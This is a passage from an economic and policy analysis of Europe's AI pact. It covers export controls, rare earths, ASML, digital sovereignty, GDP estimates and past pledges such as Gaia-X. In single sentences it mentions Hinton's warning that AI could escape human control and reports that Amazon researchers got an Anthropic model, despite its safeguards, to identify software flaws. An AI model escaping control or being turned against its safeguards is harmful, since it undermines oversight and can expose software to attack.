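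Supporters of the European effort can answer that a continent without frontier expertise has little say over how others behave. Lemke listed the ability to evaluate AI systems among the skills gained by working at the frontier. American officials raise a different objection, that slowing down would give China an advantage. That is a serious problem for a slowdown in one country, which is why Amodei's critics and supporters argue so much about whether governments could verify an international one.

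Others distrust the people delivering this message. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute was "not thrilled" to hear von der Leyen repeat Amodei's language almost word for word. Leading companies have a commercial interest in rules that make it harder for others to catch up. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory pointed out that von der Leyen praised guardrails while her Commission was loosening the EU's digital rules. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed her directness but said that Brussels still lacked clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems.

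Macron wants Europe to speed up, but he also supports safety checks on AI. EU leaders in Dublin heard from both Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has long warned that AI could escape human control (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*). In the same week Macron promoted the November agreement on AI safety, under which independent auditors are to examine frontier models before release and publish their conclusions. He said he would never set regulation against innovation, because people won't use AI that they don't trust. His position is consistent if Europe speeds up to catch up while those ahead all submit to the same checks. A slowdown among those ahead would even be Europe's best chance of catching up, so other countries have reason to be suspicious when Europeans propose one.

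### What would count as winning

The word "win" covers several different outcomes in this debate, and each rests on a different guess about the world.

| Position | What winning means | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Macron | Europeans build, own and use competitive AI | Europe can stay near the frontier on a small budget |
| Von der Leyen on adoption | European industry and public services gain most from AI | Foreign suppliers keep selling their best models |
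| Cautious investors | Data centres earn back what they cost | Waiting makes computing power much cheaper |
| Supporters of pacing | Nobody loses control of advanced AI | The leading laboratories can agree and others can check |

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Within a few years it will be clear whether American data centres paid for themselves and whether Washington kept restricting access to models. Engineers could find out sooner whether a specialised industrial model works much better when its developers start from a frontier model. If it does, von der Leyen's strategy depends more heavily on foreign suppliers than she suggested; otherwise, Macron's gigawatt is harder to justify.

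Other disagreements would remain whatever the evidence showed. If the United States could guarantee Europe cheap access to its best models forever, most of von der Leyen's economic reasons for a European frontier model would disappear. Macron would presumably still want one, because he objects to Europeans being mere consumers of a technology that shapes their lives. That is a respectable goal, but he hasn't said that pursuing it would mean slower adoption or higher spending. People who agree on the chance of a disaster can also disagree about how much risk to accept for faster growth.

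Macron is right that Europe should speed up, at least in using AI and in approving the sites and power lines that data centres need. Those steps make sense under almost every view in the table. His claim that Europe can win is much weaker. Judging by the figures for compute and investment, Europe won't overtake the United States in frontier AI by 2030, and no plan announced at the summit would change that. It has a better chance in industrial AI, where companies such as Siemens and Airbus already have the customers and data, and where being a few months behind on general-purpose models may not matter much.

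## Would the pact make Europe less dependent on the United States and China?

At the summit, Ursula von der Leyen cited the American and Chinese restrictions of the past year as a reason to invest where Europe's dependence is riskiest. The eight companies' projects only partly match that advice. They would make Europe somewhat less dependent on American data centres and AI models, but hardly less dependent on American chips. China has great power over rare earths, 17 metals used in strong magnets, lasers and electronics, but none of the projects deals with them.

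### What the two countries restricted

On 12 June 2026 the US government put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at particular AI models.

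Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after almost three weeks. The direct harm to Europe was probably small, because the model had been public for only three days and few companies could have built it into their products. Customers could also keep using older models. The shock was mostly political, and people in European capitals began to talk of a "kill switch" (The National (2026)).

A longer or later cut-off would hurt more. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such controls can reach companies that have built a model into internal tools or automated agents. When the government relaxed the order in late June, it let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again while Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted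 partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

The government acted after Amazon researchers got Fable 5, despite its safeguards, to point out flaws in software. Anthropic then found that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. But if it was right, Europeans lost access over a risk that the order did little to reduce, and they had no say in the decision.

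The United States has restricted chip sales to Europe only briefly, and never enforced the limits. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped sales of AI chips to 17 of the 27 EU countries, including Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

China's restrictions have harmed Europe more so far, although most of them began before the "past year" von der Leyen referred to. Since April 2025, exporters in China have needed a licence for each sale of any of seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in electric car magnets. Two months later, CLEPA, the European car suppliers' association, reported that Chinese officials had approved only about a quarter of applications and that some plants had stopped production. In October 2025, China announced much broader controls covering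 five more elements and foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. It suspended these after a deal with Washington, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). The April 2025 licence requirement remains in force (Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026)).

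Europe has no seat in those talks, but China's commerce ministry said in October that it would keep approving licences for Europe whatever happened to the American deal (Stenlund (2026), in *Glädjebesked för EU*). In return, it asked for European help with licences for certain Chinese buyers of goods with military uses, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). The ministry can attach conditions to a licence each month, so licensing is useful to China even when the ministry grants approval.

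The most expensive episode involved Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company whose simple chips cost a few cents each and go into nearly every car. In October 2025 the Dutch government took partial control of it on security grounds. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which had handled about 70% of the company's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The Dutch headquarters in turn stopped sending the plant silicon wafers. Carmakers feared they would have to stop production, and the supplier Bosch cut working hours at several plants. Exports were set to resume within weeks (Chaiyaporn, 2025, *Nexperia's China Chip Shipments Resume Amid US-China Trade Truce*).

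Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Its revenue fell by only about 1%. China didn't start this dispute, and a European government that takes over a Chinese-owned company should expect China to respond. But the Dutch government evidently underestimated how much German car production depended on a factory in Dongguan.

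### The supply chain, layer by layer

The table shows who supplies Europe at each layer of the AI supply chain, whether someone could cut off the supply, and whether anything announced around the summit would change that. It includes raw materials and memory as additional layers.

| Layer | Main suppliers | Could someone cut the supply? | Announced project that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | China, which refines over 90% | Yes, by refusing licences | None |
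| Chipmaking machines | ASML; American and Japanese makers of other tools | Partly | None |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia and AMD, both American | Yes, for new chips | Design centres, but for cars, aircraft and robots |
| Manufacture of AI chips | TSMC in Taiwan | Yes, through war, blockade or an American order | None |
| Memory for AI chips | South Korean and American companies | Less likely | None |
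| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Yes, within hours | Mistral and ASML's computing capacity; gigafactories |
| AI models | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google; Mistral | Yes, within hours, if the supplier runs the model | Models for cars and aircraft; EFAI |
| Applications | SAP and Siemens; many American companies | Partly | None of its own |

The projects are concentrated near the top of the AI stack. That is partly sensible, since a supplier can cut off a cloud service or a model faster than anything else in the stack. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about 70% of the European cloud market, so Europe has a lot to replace.

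Mistral's planned data centre capacity would be enough for ministries, hospitals and defence companies with especially sensitive work, but far too little for the European economy. The National (2026) reported that in June the European Commission proposed raising Europe's capacity to 65 gigawatts within a decade. The 200 megawatts that Mistral wants by the end of 2027 would be 0.3% of that, and its full gigawatt about 1.5%.

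Even a small specialised model can make a company less dependent on foreign suppliers. If BMW keeps its crash model on its own computers, the US government can't switch it off. The same is true of any model whose weights a company has downloaded, including American and Chinese ones, though the developer can still refuse to release the next version.

The chip design centres might reduce European carmakers' use of American chips in vehicles, but probably not their dependence on TSMC. TSMC's joint factory in Dresden won't help with AI training, because it will make older types of chip, mainly for cars and industry.

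More data centres could even increase Europe's dependence on American chips. EU countries already spend about 264 billion euros a year on digital products and services from outside the bloc, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks to cut reliance on US and China tech giants*, and every European data centre that uses Nvidia processors adds to that spending. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute told Soares and Jahangir that Europe was taking digital sovereignty more seriously than ever but had not managed to reduce its dependencies "on the ground".

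### One Mistral data centre

Mistral's 44-megawatt site south of Paris is a good test because it is about as European as a large AI data centre can currently be.

The processors are American. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed 830 million dollars to buy 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 processors for the site. Nvidia also supplies much of the networking and the software that runs on the processors. TSMC makes the chips, mostly in Taiwan. The processors also need very fast memory, most of which comes from SK Hynix in South Korea. Samsung and the American company Micron supply the rest. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs 50 to 60 billion dollars, of which Nvidia gets about 35 billion. By that estimate, 60 to 70% of the money goes to one American company.

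Five of the seven banks behind Mistral's loan are French, and the others are HSBC and Japan's MUFG. Lenders usually can't demand immediate repayment while the borrower keeps paying, so foreign financing is a weak way to put pressure on Mistral. Microsoft's promise to fund some of the Nvidia chips at Mistral's European sites deserves more scrutiny, because if Microsoft owns those chips, an American order could apply to them even in France.

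The electricity is the most secure part. Running nonstop, the site would use almost 0.4 terawatt-hours a year, less than half a percent of France's net power exports in 2025. Most French electricity is nuclear. France imports the uranium, but from several countries, and a reactor runs for a year or more on one load of fuel.

Now suppose that Washington banned all sales of AI chips and spare parts to Europe. Mistral's processors would keep working. Some would break, and the best public figures on how many come from Meta, which had so many failures while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 GPUs that the yearly rate works out at about 9%. At that rate, 13,800 processors without replacements become about 10,400 after three years:

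13,800 × 0.91³ ≈ 10,400

That estimate is pessimistic, since engineers can repair many of these faults. The larger loss would be that competitors elsewhere had better chips for three years.

A customer of an American cloud or model company could lose service in a single evening, as Anthropic's users did in June. If Europe had its own data centre, service would instead decline over several years, leaving time to negotiate or find other suppliers. This is the best argument for the computing project. It holds even if the chips aren't European, as long as Europeans own them and can run them without online permission from the manufacturer.

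### ASML's monopoly and its limits

ASML's monopoly covers extreme ultraviolet (EUV) printing machines. Inside each one, a laser hits tiny drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, and the hot tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, short enough to print the finest patterns on a chip. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and guides the light with extremely smooth mirrors. ASML and its partners needed about two decades to make the machines reliable. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, ASML's rivals in older machines, gave up trying to build EUV machines.

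TSMC can't make Nvidia's chips without ASML. That gives the Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports, theoretical power over the whole AI industry. Refusing new machines would take a year or more to hurt chipmakers, because they already have many in operation, but refusing spare parts and maintenance would hurt them much sooner. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML can disable its EUV machines remotely.

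Europe would find this power hard to use against the United States. The light source, the part with the tin drops, comes from a San Diego factory that ASML acquired with the American company Cymer in 2013. If Washington stopped those deliveries, ASML would have to stop making EUV machines until it had built a replacement factory, which would probably take years. The mirrors come from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, both in Germany, so neither side can build the machine alone.

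An embargo would also hurt European companies and Asian chipmakers before it hurt the United States. ASML sells almost nothing in Europe, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), so it would lose most of its revenue. Its largest customers are in Taiwan and South Korea, which have done nothing to Europe. A shortage of TSMC chips would also affect Mistral, probably before Microsoft, which can pay more. No European government would impose an embargo over a three-week loss of Claude. ASML's monopoly may deter an extreme American measure, such as a full ban on AI chips for Europe, but it is of little use in ordinary disputes.

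American export controls also limit ASML's independence. They usually cover a foreign-made product bound for China only if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. The United States wrote a stricter rule for chipmaking tools in December 2024 but exempted Dutch and Japanese machines. Under the MATCH Act, the Netherlands, Japan and other countries would have 150 days to copy American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they refused, the US Commerce Department could claim authority over any foreign machine that contains American technology.

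The bill targets deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV. Chinese chipmakers, who can't buy EUV machines, spent more than 13 billion dollars on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. By printing each layer several times, they can make fairly advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors. The American sponsors therefore have a serious security argument. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told the Dutch newspaper FD that the United States and the Netherlands share an interest in the matter. He expects China to use the machines to build an industry that eventually displaces ASML.

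The bill would stop ASML from selling new machines in China and from repairing those already there. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). IO+ reported that up to 9 billion dollars of sales are at risk, though people usually cite only the 1 to 1.5 billion in service revenue. ASML could survive the loss, because it made a net profit of 5 billion euros in the third quarter alone and other customers might well buy some of the machines that China no longer could.

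The loss of leverage may be worse for Europe than the loss of money. The Netherlands could now threaten to stop repairing ASML's machines in China if China held back rare earths. Once ASML has left China, the Netherlands can no longer make that threat, but China can still hold back rare earths. ASML might also break the law in one country or the other, since China adopted decrees this year that punish foreign companies for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

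The Dutch government strongly opposes the bill and has called its reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". If the bill passes, he plans to ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, as Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, wrote in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, citing Reuters. His plan to ask for leniency first suggests that the Dutch government thinks it has limited leverage over Washington.

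### What sovereignty should mean

Europeans who call for technological sovereignty disagree about what it requires. Some want European suppliers at every layer. The German employers' federations BDI and BDA and their French counterpart MEDEF want Europe to be able to act independently "across entire value chains". A speech published by the Élysée argued for Europe as an "independent power" that protects its producers, and dismissed compromise with those who harm its economy as "happy vassalization".

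The best argument for having every layer at home is that losing one layer can stop everything that depends on it. Nexperia's chips cost a few cents each, but a shortage of them threatened to stop car factories, so it is risky to assume in advance that any layer is too unimportant to matter. A country with every layer at home also doesn't have to guess who will govern its suppliers in ten years.

The cost would be very high. In 2021 the American chip industry's association and the consultancy BCG estimated that self-sufficient regional supply chains for chips would take at least a trillion dollars of investment worldwide and raise chip prices by 35 to 65%. The association lobbies for open trade in chips, so these figures may be high, but data centres alone would strain any budget. The Commission's 65-gigawatt plan includes 200 billion euros of private investment, which at Arthur Mensch's price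 would pay for less than 5 gigawatts of AI data centres. Ordinary data centres are much cheaper but less useful for AI. No country has achieved full supply so far. The United States needs ASML and TSMC, and China, which has tried hardest, still makes its best AI chips on Dutch machines.

A cheaper aim is to control a few things that others can't do without. France and the Netherlands took this view in September, writing in the paper published by the Dutch government that Europe "must remain indispensable" in AI and computing. China has shown that this approach can work. It announced broad rare-earth controls in October 2025, and within about three weeks it had a truce in which Washington also suspended some of its own restrictions.

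Being indispensable costs governments little money, since ASML pays for most of its own research. It is harder politically, because a threat only works if the other side believes it. Since 2023 the EU has had a law that lets it retaliate against economic coercion, including by restricting exports, but it did not use the law even when Donald Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland.

Using such power also gives customers a reason to find a substitute. After Nexperia's Dutch headquarters stopped supplying wafers to its Chinese business, that business took less than eleven months to source nearly all its chips in China, according to its chief executive in a Chinese state media report (任, 2026, *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp*). Nexperia may be splitting into separate Chinese and European supply chains (Li, 2026, *One Nexperia, two supply chains?*). ASML's customers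 have the same incentive, but EUV machines are far harder to replace than simple transistors, so finding a substitute would take them much longer.

Diversification is the least drastic option. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in June that 80% of Europe's technologies come from outside and that sovereignty does not mean protectionism or isolation (Arab News' *EU tech chief warns of reliance on US companies* (2026)). On this view, Europe can keep importing technology as long as no single government can cut off the supply.

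A second supplier gives more protection when its risks are independent of the first's. If each supplier has a 5% chance of being cut off in a given year and the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If both are under the same government, it may still be close to 5%. Buying from AMD as well as Nvidia should lower prices, but it gives little protection against US restrictions or a war over Taiwan, because both companies are American and rely on TSMC. A supplier that provides real diversification is often more expensive or worse, and for training chips there is no good one outside the United States that Europe could simply switch to.

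Europe should keep its lead in chipmaking machines, where it is already indispensable, and own enough data centres to keep essential services running through a dispute. It will have to depend on the United States for AI chips for years, and can best limit the damage by holding spare parts and owning its processors outright.

Rare earths are the easiest dependence to reduce, but the summit's projects leave them out. According to Eurostat, the EU's imports of rare-earth metals and compounds cost only about 100 million euros in 2024, so a year's reserve would cost about as much as 2 megawatts of AI data centre. A reserve would also have to include finished magnets, which cost far more and contain most of the rare earths that European factories use. New suppliers will take time to develop, although a magnet factory opened in Estonia in 2025. Stocks of magnets would protect BMW and Siemens from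 supply interruptions, which have already stopped European production lines, for a small fraction of what governments and companies want to spend on computing.

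## Could the projects add 150 billion euros a year to Europe's economy?

An extra 150 billion euros a year is a reasonable guess at what Europe might gain from AI as a whole, but it is far too much to expect from the eight companies' projects. The French presidency said the projects could add up to 150 billion euros a year to European GDP by 2030–2035, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Yehaiten described the figure as a projection. Neither article names the economists behind the estimate or explains their method or assumptions, so readers cannot check it.

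The wording is also ambiguous. "Annually" most likely means that GDP in each of those years would be 150 billion euros higher than without the projects. If the projects instead added another 150 billion every year, GDP would be 750 billion higher after five years, which is hard to believe. Euronews left out GDP in its summary and wrote that the projects could generate up to 150 billion euros a year, which readers could easily mistake for revenue.

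### How much 150 billion euros is

Eurostat put the EU's GDP in 2025 at between 18 and 19 trillion euros, so 150 billion is about 0.8% of it, or roughly 330 euros per resident. That is about half of the EU's growth in 2025. The share will be smaller by the 2030s if the presidency meant euros at that decade's prices. If GDP grows by 3.5% a year, including inflation, it will be almost 24 trillion euros in 2032, and 150 billion will be 0.6% of it.

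The seven listed companies had combined revenue of about 396 billion euros in 2025, and Mistral, the eighth, is too small to change the total much. GDP counts only the value a company adds to the goods and services it buys. If BMW sells a car for 50,000 euros and has paid its suppliers 35,000, it contributes 15,000. A company's contribution roughly equals its wages, profits and depreciation. For these seven, that is perhaps 40% of revenue, or 160 billion euros, a good part of it outside Europe. To add 150 billion euros a year themselves, they would have to almost double their worldwide contribution, so most of the gain would have to come from their customers and suppliers.

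The 150 billion euros a year is also a lot compared with the money involved. The four joint projects have no published price, and the presidency's estimate doesn't cover the other 80 companies' projects, which are worth about 3 billion euros. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated in 2013 that a dollar of corporate research in the United States returns about 55 cents a year to society, including the benefits to other companies. At that rate, a return of 150 billion euros a year would take about 270 billion euros of research, which is what the seven listed companies spend on R&D in seven years.

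A rough tally of the projects, on generous assumptions, also falls well short:

- Mistral's full gigawatt of data centres could power 330,000 to 500,000 advanced GPUs. If customers rented all of them nonstop at 3 euros an hour, they would bring in 9 to 13 billion euros a year.
- If AI made all the R&D of the seven listed companies a fifth cheaper, they would save about 8 billion euros a year.
- The European car industry spends about 85 billion euros a year on R&D. If the rest of the industry saved a fifth as well, that would be another 15 billion.
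- If each of BMW's 2.5 million cars a year contained 500 euros' worth of chips from the new design centres, the chips would be worth 1.25 billion, and the factories that made them would keep part of that.

The total is at most 37 billion euros, a quarter of the presidency's figure. The low-emission aircraft would add little before 2035. GDP also overstates how much Europeans would gain from some of the data centre income, because it doesn't subtract the value of equipment that wears out. If a data centre adds 10 billion euros a year to GDP while 8 billion euros' worth of American chips wear out, Europeans are only 2 billion euros better off.

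### How economists estimate the effect of AI on output

Economists often start from tasks. If AI makes a tenth of all work 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 2% fewer resources. Output then rises by about 2%, provided the freed workers and machines are just as productive elsewhere. Charles Hulten showed in 1978 why such a simple multiplication works for small changes. Because many companies won't use the technology, the calculation needs a third factor:

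GDP gain = share of tasks affected × cost saving per task × share of adoption

Daron Acemoglu applied this method to the United States in 2024. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their share of the economy, and that companies would find it profitable to use for 23% of those tasks within ten years. In the experiments he relied on, AI cut labour costs by 27% on average. Labour is a little over half of all costs, so total costs fell by about 14%. On these figures, AI would raise productivity by less than 0.7% over ten years. Extra investment would bring the gain in GDP to around 1%.

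Slightly more optimistic assumptions bring the gain in Europe to 150 billion euros. If AI affects 20% of tasks and cuts their cost by 16%, and companies use it for a quarter of them, the gain is 0.2 × 0.16 × 0.25, or 0.8% of GDP. With a GDP of 18.75 trillion euros, that is 150 billion. The table shows the gain when one assumption changes at a time and when all three change together.

| Assumption changed | Low value | Gain (billion euros) | High value | Gain (billion euros) |
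|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected (20%) | 10% | 75 | 40% | 300 |
| Cost saving per task (16%) | 10% | 94 | 30% | 281 |
| Share of adoption (25%) | 10% | 60 | 50% | 300 |
| All three | – | 19 | – | 1,125 |

None of these values is absurd, yet the highest result is 60 times the lowest. Anyone could reach 150 billion euros by choosing defensible inputs, so an estimate is of little use without its assumptions.

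Adoption is especially hard to judge. Eurostat's figure of 20% for EU companies in 2025 includes those where only the marketing department uses AI, to write advertisements. The share of tasks done with AI was probably well below 20%. Cost savings may be higher than in the table, because the experiments behind most published estimates tested models from 2023 or earlier, and AI agents now complete work that those models couldn't attempt.

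The method can also err in either direction even if its inputs are accurate. It overstates the gain if people who lose their jobs to AI stay unemployed or move to less productive work. It understates the gain from new products, since a much better aircraft is worth more than the savings on its design. The presidency may have counted such products, which would be fair but would make the estimate even more speculative.

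Consultants often use another method, which counts the money a project spends and then adds the spending of its suppliers and their workers. This produces large totals, which governments like, but it usually assumes that all those workers would otherwise be unemployed, even though most chip designers and electricians in Europe already have jobs.

### Published estimates for Europe

In 2025 Florian Misch and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) applied Acemoglu's approach to 31 European countries. They expected AI to raise productivity by around 1% in total over five years, with larger gains in richer countries. For the European Central Bank's annual forum in 2024, the economist Antonin Bergeaud estimated a gain of roughly 3% over ten years in the euro area. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, were more optimistic in 2025, expecting AI to add 0.4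 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain over ten years. The gain could be half as large in some other members of the G7, which includes Germany, France and Italy.

France's own AI commission was even more optimistic. In March 2024 it told the government that AI could raise GDP in France alone by 250 to 420 billion euros within ten years. It based this forecast mainly on the growth that followed electricity and computers, and whether AI will spread in the same way is uncertain.

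Figures for technology in general are even larger. The World Economic Forum's white paper *Europe in the Intelligent Age* warns that Europe could lose 2 to 4 trillion euros of GDP a year by 2040. That range covers 14 critical technologies, so it can't be used to check an estimate for AI alone. It does show how uncertain such forecasts are, because its low and high figures differ by more than 13 times the presidency's whole estimate.

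The IMF study is the most useful comparison because it covers Europe and a similar period. IMF economists expected all AI, whoever supplied it, to add about 1% to GDP, which is almost 190 billion euros for the EU. The presidency's upper figure of 150 billion is about 80% of that. The economists may well have been too pessimistic, given how much AI has improved since. But better AI also raises the gain from American and Chinese models, and doesn't increase the share that comes from Mistral or Siemens.

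### Gains that would come anyway

An estimate of what the projects add should compare Europe with them to Europe without them. Without the projects, European companies would still use AI, mostly from American suppliers, and would get much of the same benefit.

Suppose a manufacturer pays Mistral 1 million euros a year for a model that saves it 10 million, and an American model at the same price would have saved it 9.5 million. The manufacturer is half a million better off with Mistral, and up to 1 million in fees stays in Europe. Mistral therefore adds at most 1.5 million euros a year to Europe's economy, and crediting it with the full 10 million would overstate its contribution almost sevenfold. Even 1.5 million is too high, because Mistral pays part of its fee to Nvidia and its engineers would have produced something useful in other jobs. If Mistral's model were worse than the American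 one, the manufacturer would lose money by choosing it.

The crash model does better in this comparison, because American developers lack BMW's archive and have shown less interest in car bodies than in programming and office work. Without the project BMW might have had to wait years for something similar. But the December pledge adds only what the companies do beyond their earlier contract.

The projects' best chance of a large effect is probably to attract hospitals, ministries and defence companies that might trust a European AI supplier but not an American one. In the example that reaches 150 billion euros, each percentage point of adoption is worth 6 billion a year. If the projects brought in cautious users who account for 2% of the affected work, Europe would gain 12 billion a year. To add 150 billion in this way, they would have to double adoption from 25% to 50%. That is hard to imagine,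 because a lack of skills and poor data hold back many companies more than the supplier's nationality does.

The projects also have some value as insurance against losing access to American AI. If a three-month cut-off cost Europe a quarter of an annual gain of 150 billion euros, it would lose about 38 billion. If the chance of such a cut-off were 5% each year, complete protection would be worth almost 2 billion euros a year. Mistral's planned capacity could protect only a small part of the economy, though perhaps the part where an interruption would do the most harm.

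It would be a very good result if these effects together added 10 to 30 billion euros a year by 2035. That range is a rough judgement, and a breakthrough in industrial AI could make it too low. Reaching 150 billion would probably take several breakthroughs that foreign competitors failed to match.

### Why "up to" misleads

"Up to 150 billion" gives only the top of a range. The presidency could have meant that the chance of reaching that figure was one in three or one in a thousand, and a gain of zero would also fit its wording.

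The problem grows when a forecaster adds up the best results of several projects. Suppose each of the four joint projects has a 20% chance of adding 37.5 billion euros a year and otherwise adds nothing. If their chances are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 0.2⁴, or 0.16% (about one in 600), and the chance that all four fail is 41%. The average gain is 30 billion euros a year. "Up to 150 billion" would be true of these projects, but anyone who planned a budget around that amount would almost certainly be disappointed. In reality their chances are linked because three of the four involve Mistral, so complete success and complete failure are both more likely than in the example.

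Nobody will be able to find the result in the GDP statistics either. A gain of 0.8% spread over the nine years from 2027 to 2035 would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, and statisticians often revise growth figures by more than that. A better test would be the companies' own records of how much computing capacity they have sold, how many cars use the new chips, and how many months the models have saved in developing a car.

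## What came of earlier European AI pledges?

Most large European technology pledges since 2020 have so far produced less than their announcements suggested. The parts that companies did build usually had a committed user from early on. There are only a handful of cases, and some of the deadlines are still years away, so they aren't enough to estimate a success rate for the December pledge, but they help identify which of the eight companies' projects resemble the ones that worked.

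### Gaia-X

On 4 June 2020 the German and French economy ministers, Peter Altmaier and Bruno Le Maire, presented Gaia-X, a plan to connect Europe's scattered cloud providers. *GAIA-X*, an analysis published at the time by the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, described it as an alternative to the American and Chinese cloud giants, with 22 companies taking part at first, including BMW, SAP and Siemens. That September von der Leyen promised to "build a European cloud" based on Gaia-X, according to Urgent Communications' *Cloud burst*. The research firm Forrester said services were supposed to be ready for customers by 2021.

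More than six years after the launch of Gaia-X, the association behind it writes rules and software for sharing data but doesn't rent out servers. For example, a parts maker might want to send BMW its emissions data without BMW passing the data on to a competitor. Gaia-X's specifications cover how the two companies prove who they are, attach conditions to the data, and check that a service follows the rules. The companies still have to get their storage and computing from another provider, quite possibly Amazon or Microsoft.

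Gaia-X's leaders say they never meant to build a cloud, and the Elcano analysis supports them, since it explained in 2020 that the platform would be neither a new operator nor a data centre. But von der Leyen's sentence is hard to read as referring to anything except a cloud. The members also disagreed about what Gaia-X should be. Francesco Bonfiglio, the association's former chief executive, told the AI Now Institute that some wanted a European Amazon, others a lobby for restrictions on American companies, and others a body that would set compulsory standards.

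Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Huawei joined too. Bonfiglio thinks it was right to admit them, and says competition rules required it. He thinks the mistake was letting lobbyists inside and outside the association weaken the requirements. The French cloud company Scaleway, a founding member, left and complained that the large foreign companies had overwhelmed the technical committees with proposals.

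The harshest criticism is in *Gaia-X is a distraction which should be abandoned*, by the Dutch software developer Bert Hubert on berthub.eu. He looked in the Gaia-X documents for definitions of basic cloud services, such as file storage and virtual machines, and found none, so providers couldn't use the documents to build compatible services. He also argued that Gaia-X did harm because officials who thought a European cloud was already on its way lost interest in other projects, which is plausible but hard to prove. Hubert also repeated hearsay that the public cost might exceed 200 million euros.

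Bonfiglio puts European cloud companies' market share at 26% in 2017 and 10% in 2020, so on his figures almost all of the fall came before Gaia-X existed and can't fairly be blamed on it. But Gaia-X didn't solve the problem either. In November 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) described a bill meant to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign cloud providers, which is roughly the aim Altmaier and Le Maire started with.

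The data-sharing work has gone better. In *Gaia-X Lives*, the current chief executive, Ulrich Ahle, counted more than 180 uses of the framework across Europe, though some may be little more than trials. In October 2026, according to El Español's *Ulrich Ahle (Gaia-X)* (2026), he said that Europe could no longer be content with paying for pilots and that data-sharing networks had to survive without public money, which suggests that most of them did not yet do so.

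Ahle's best example is Catena-X, a network through which carmakers and their suppliers exchange data on parts and emissions. In 2023 ten companies, including BMW, SAP and Siemens, founded a business called Cofinity-X to run services for it. Carmakers can also press their suppliers to join, so the network has users that a general European cloud never had. Bonfiglio says that if he could start Gaia-X again, he would set up an operating company alongside the body that writes the standards, which is roughly what the car industry did.

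### The 109 billion euros for France

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Macron announced 109 billion euros of private investment in AI in France. He called the sum "confirmed", according to the transcript on the French government site Vie publique. SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025) reported that most of it was for data centres and that the United Arab Emirates would provide 30 to 50 billion. The Tunisian business magazine Managers listed 20 billion from the Canadian investor Brookfield by 2030 and 6 billion from Amazon.

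The total combined plans by separate investors, so no single organisation had to deliver it. Some of the money announced that week wasn't new. The French telecoms group Iliad publicised 3 billion euros of AI spending at the summit, but those plans were already under way (Lennighan, 2025, *Iliad to spend €3 billion on AI*).

One of the most specific promises came from Fluidstack, a company founded in London that rents out AI computing. It signed a memorandum with the French government for a first phase costing 10 billion euros, due to start operating in 2026 (World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity*). The project was later planned for Bosquel, in northern France, with a capacity of 1 gigawatt. In March 2026 Fluidstack pulled out. It had won larger contracts in the United States, according to The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects,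 Pivoting to US expansion* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. A few months earlier Anthropic had announced 50 billion dollars of American data centres with Fluidstack as its partner.

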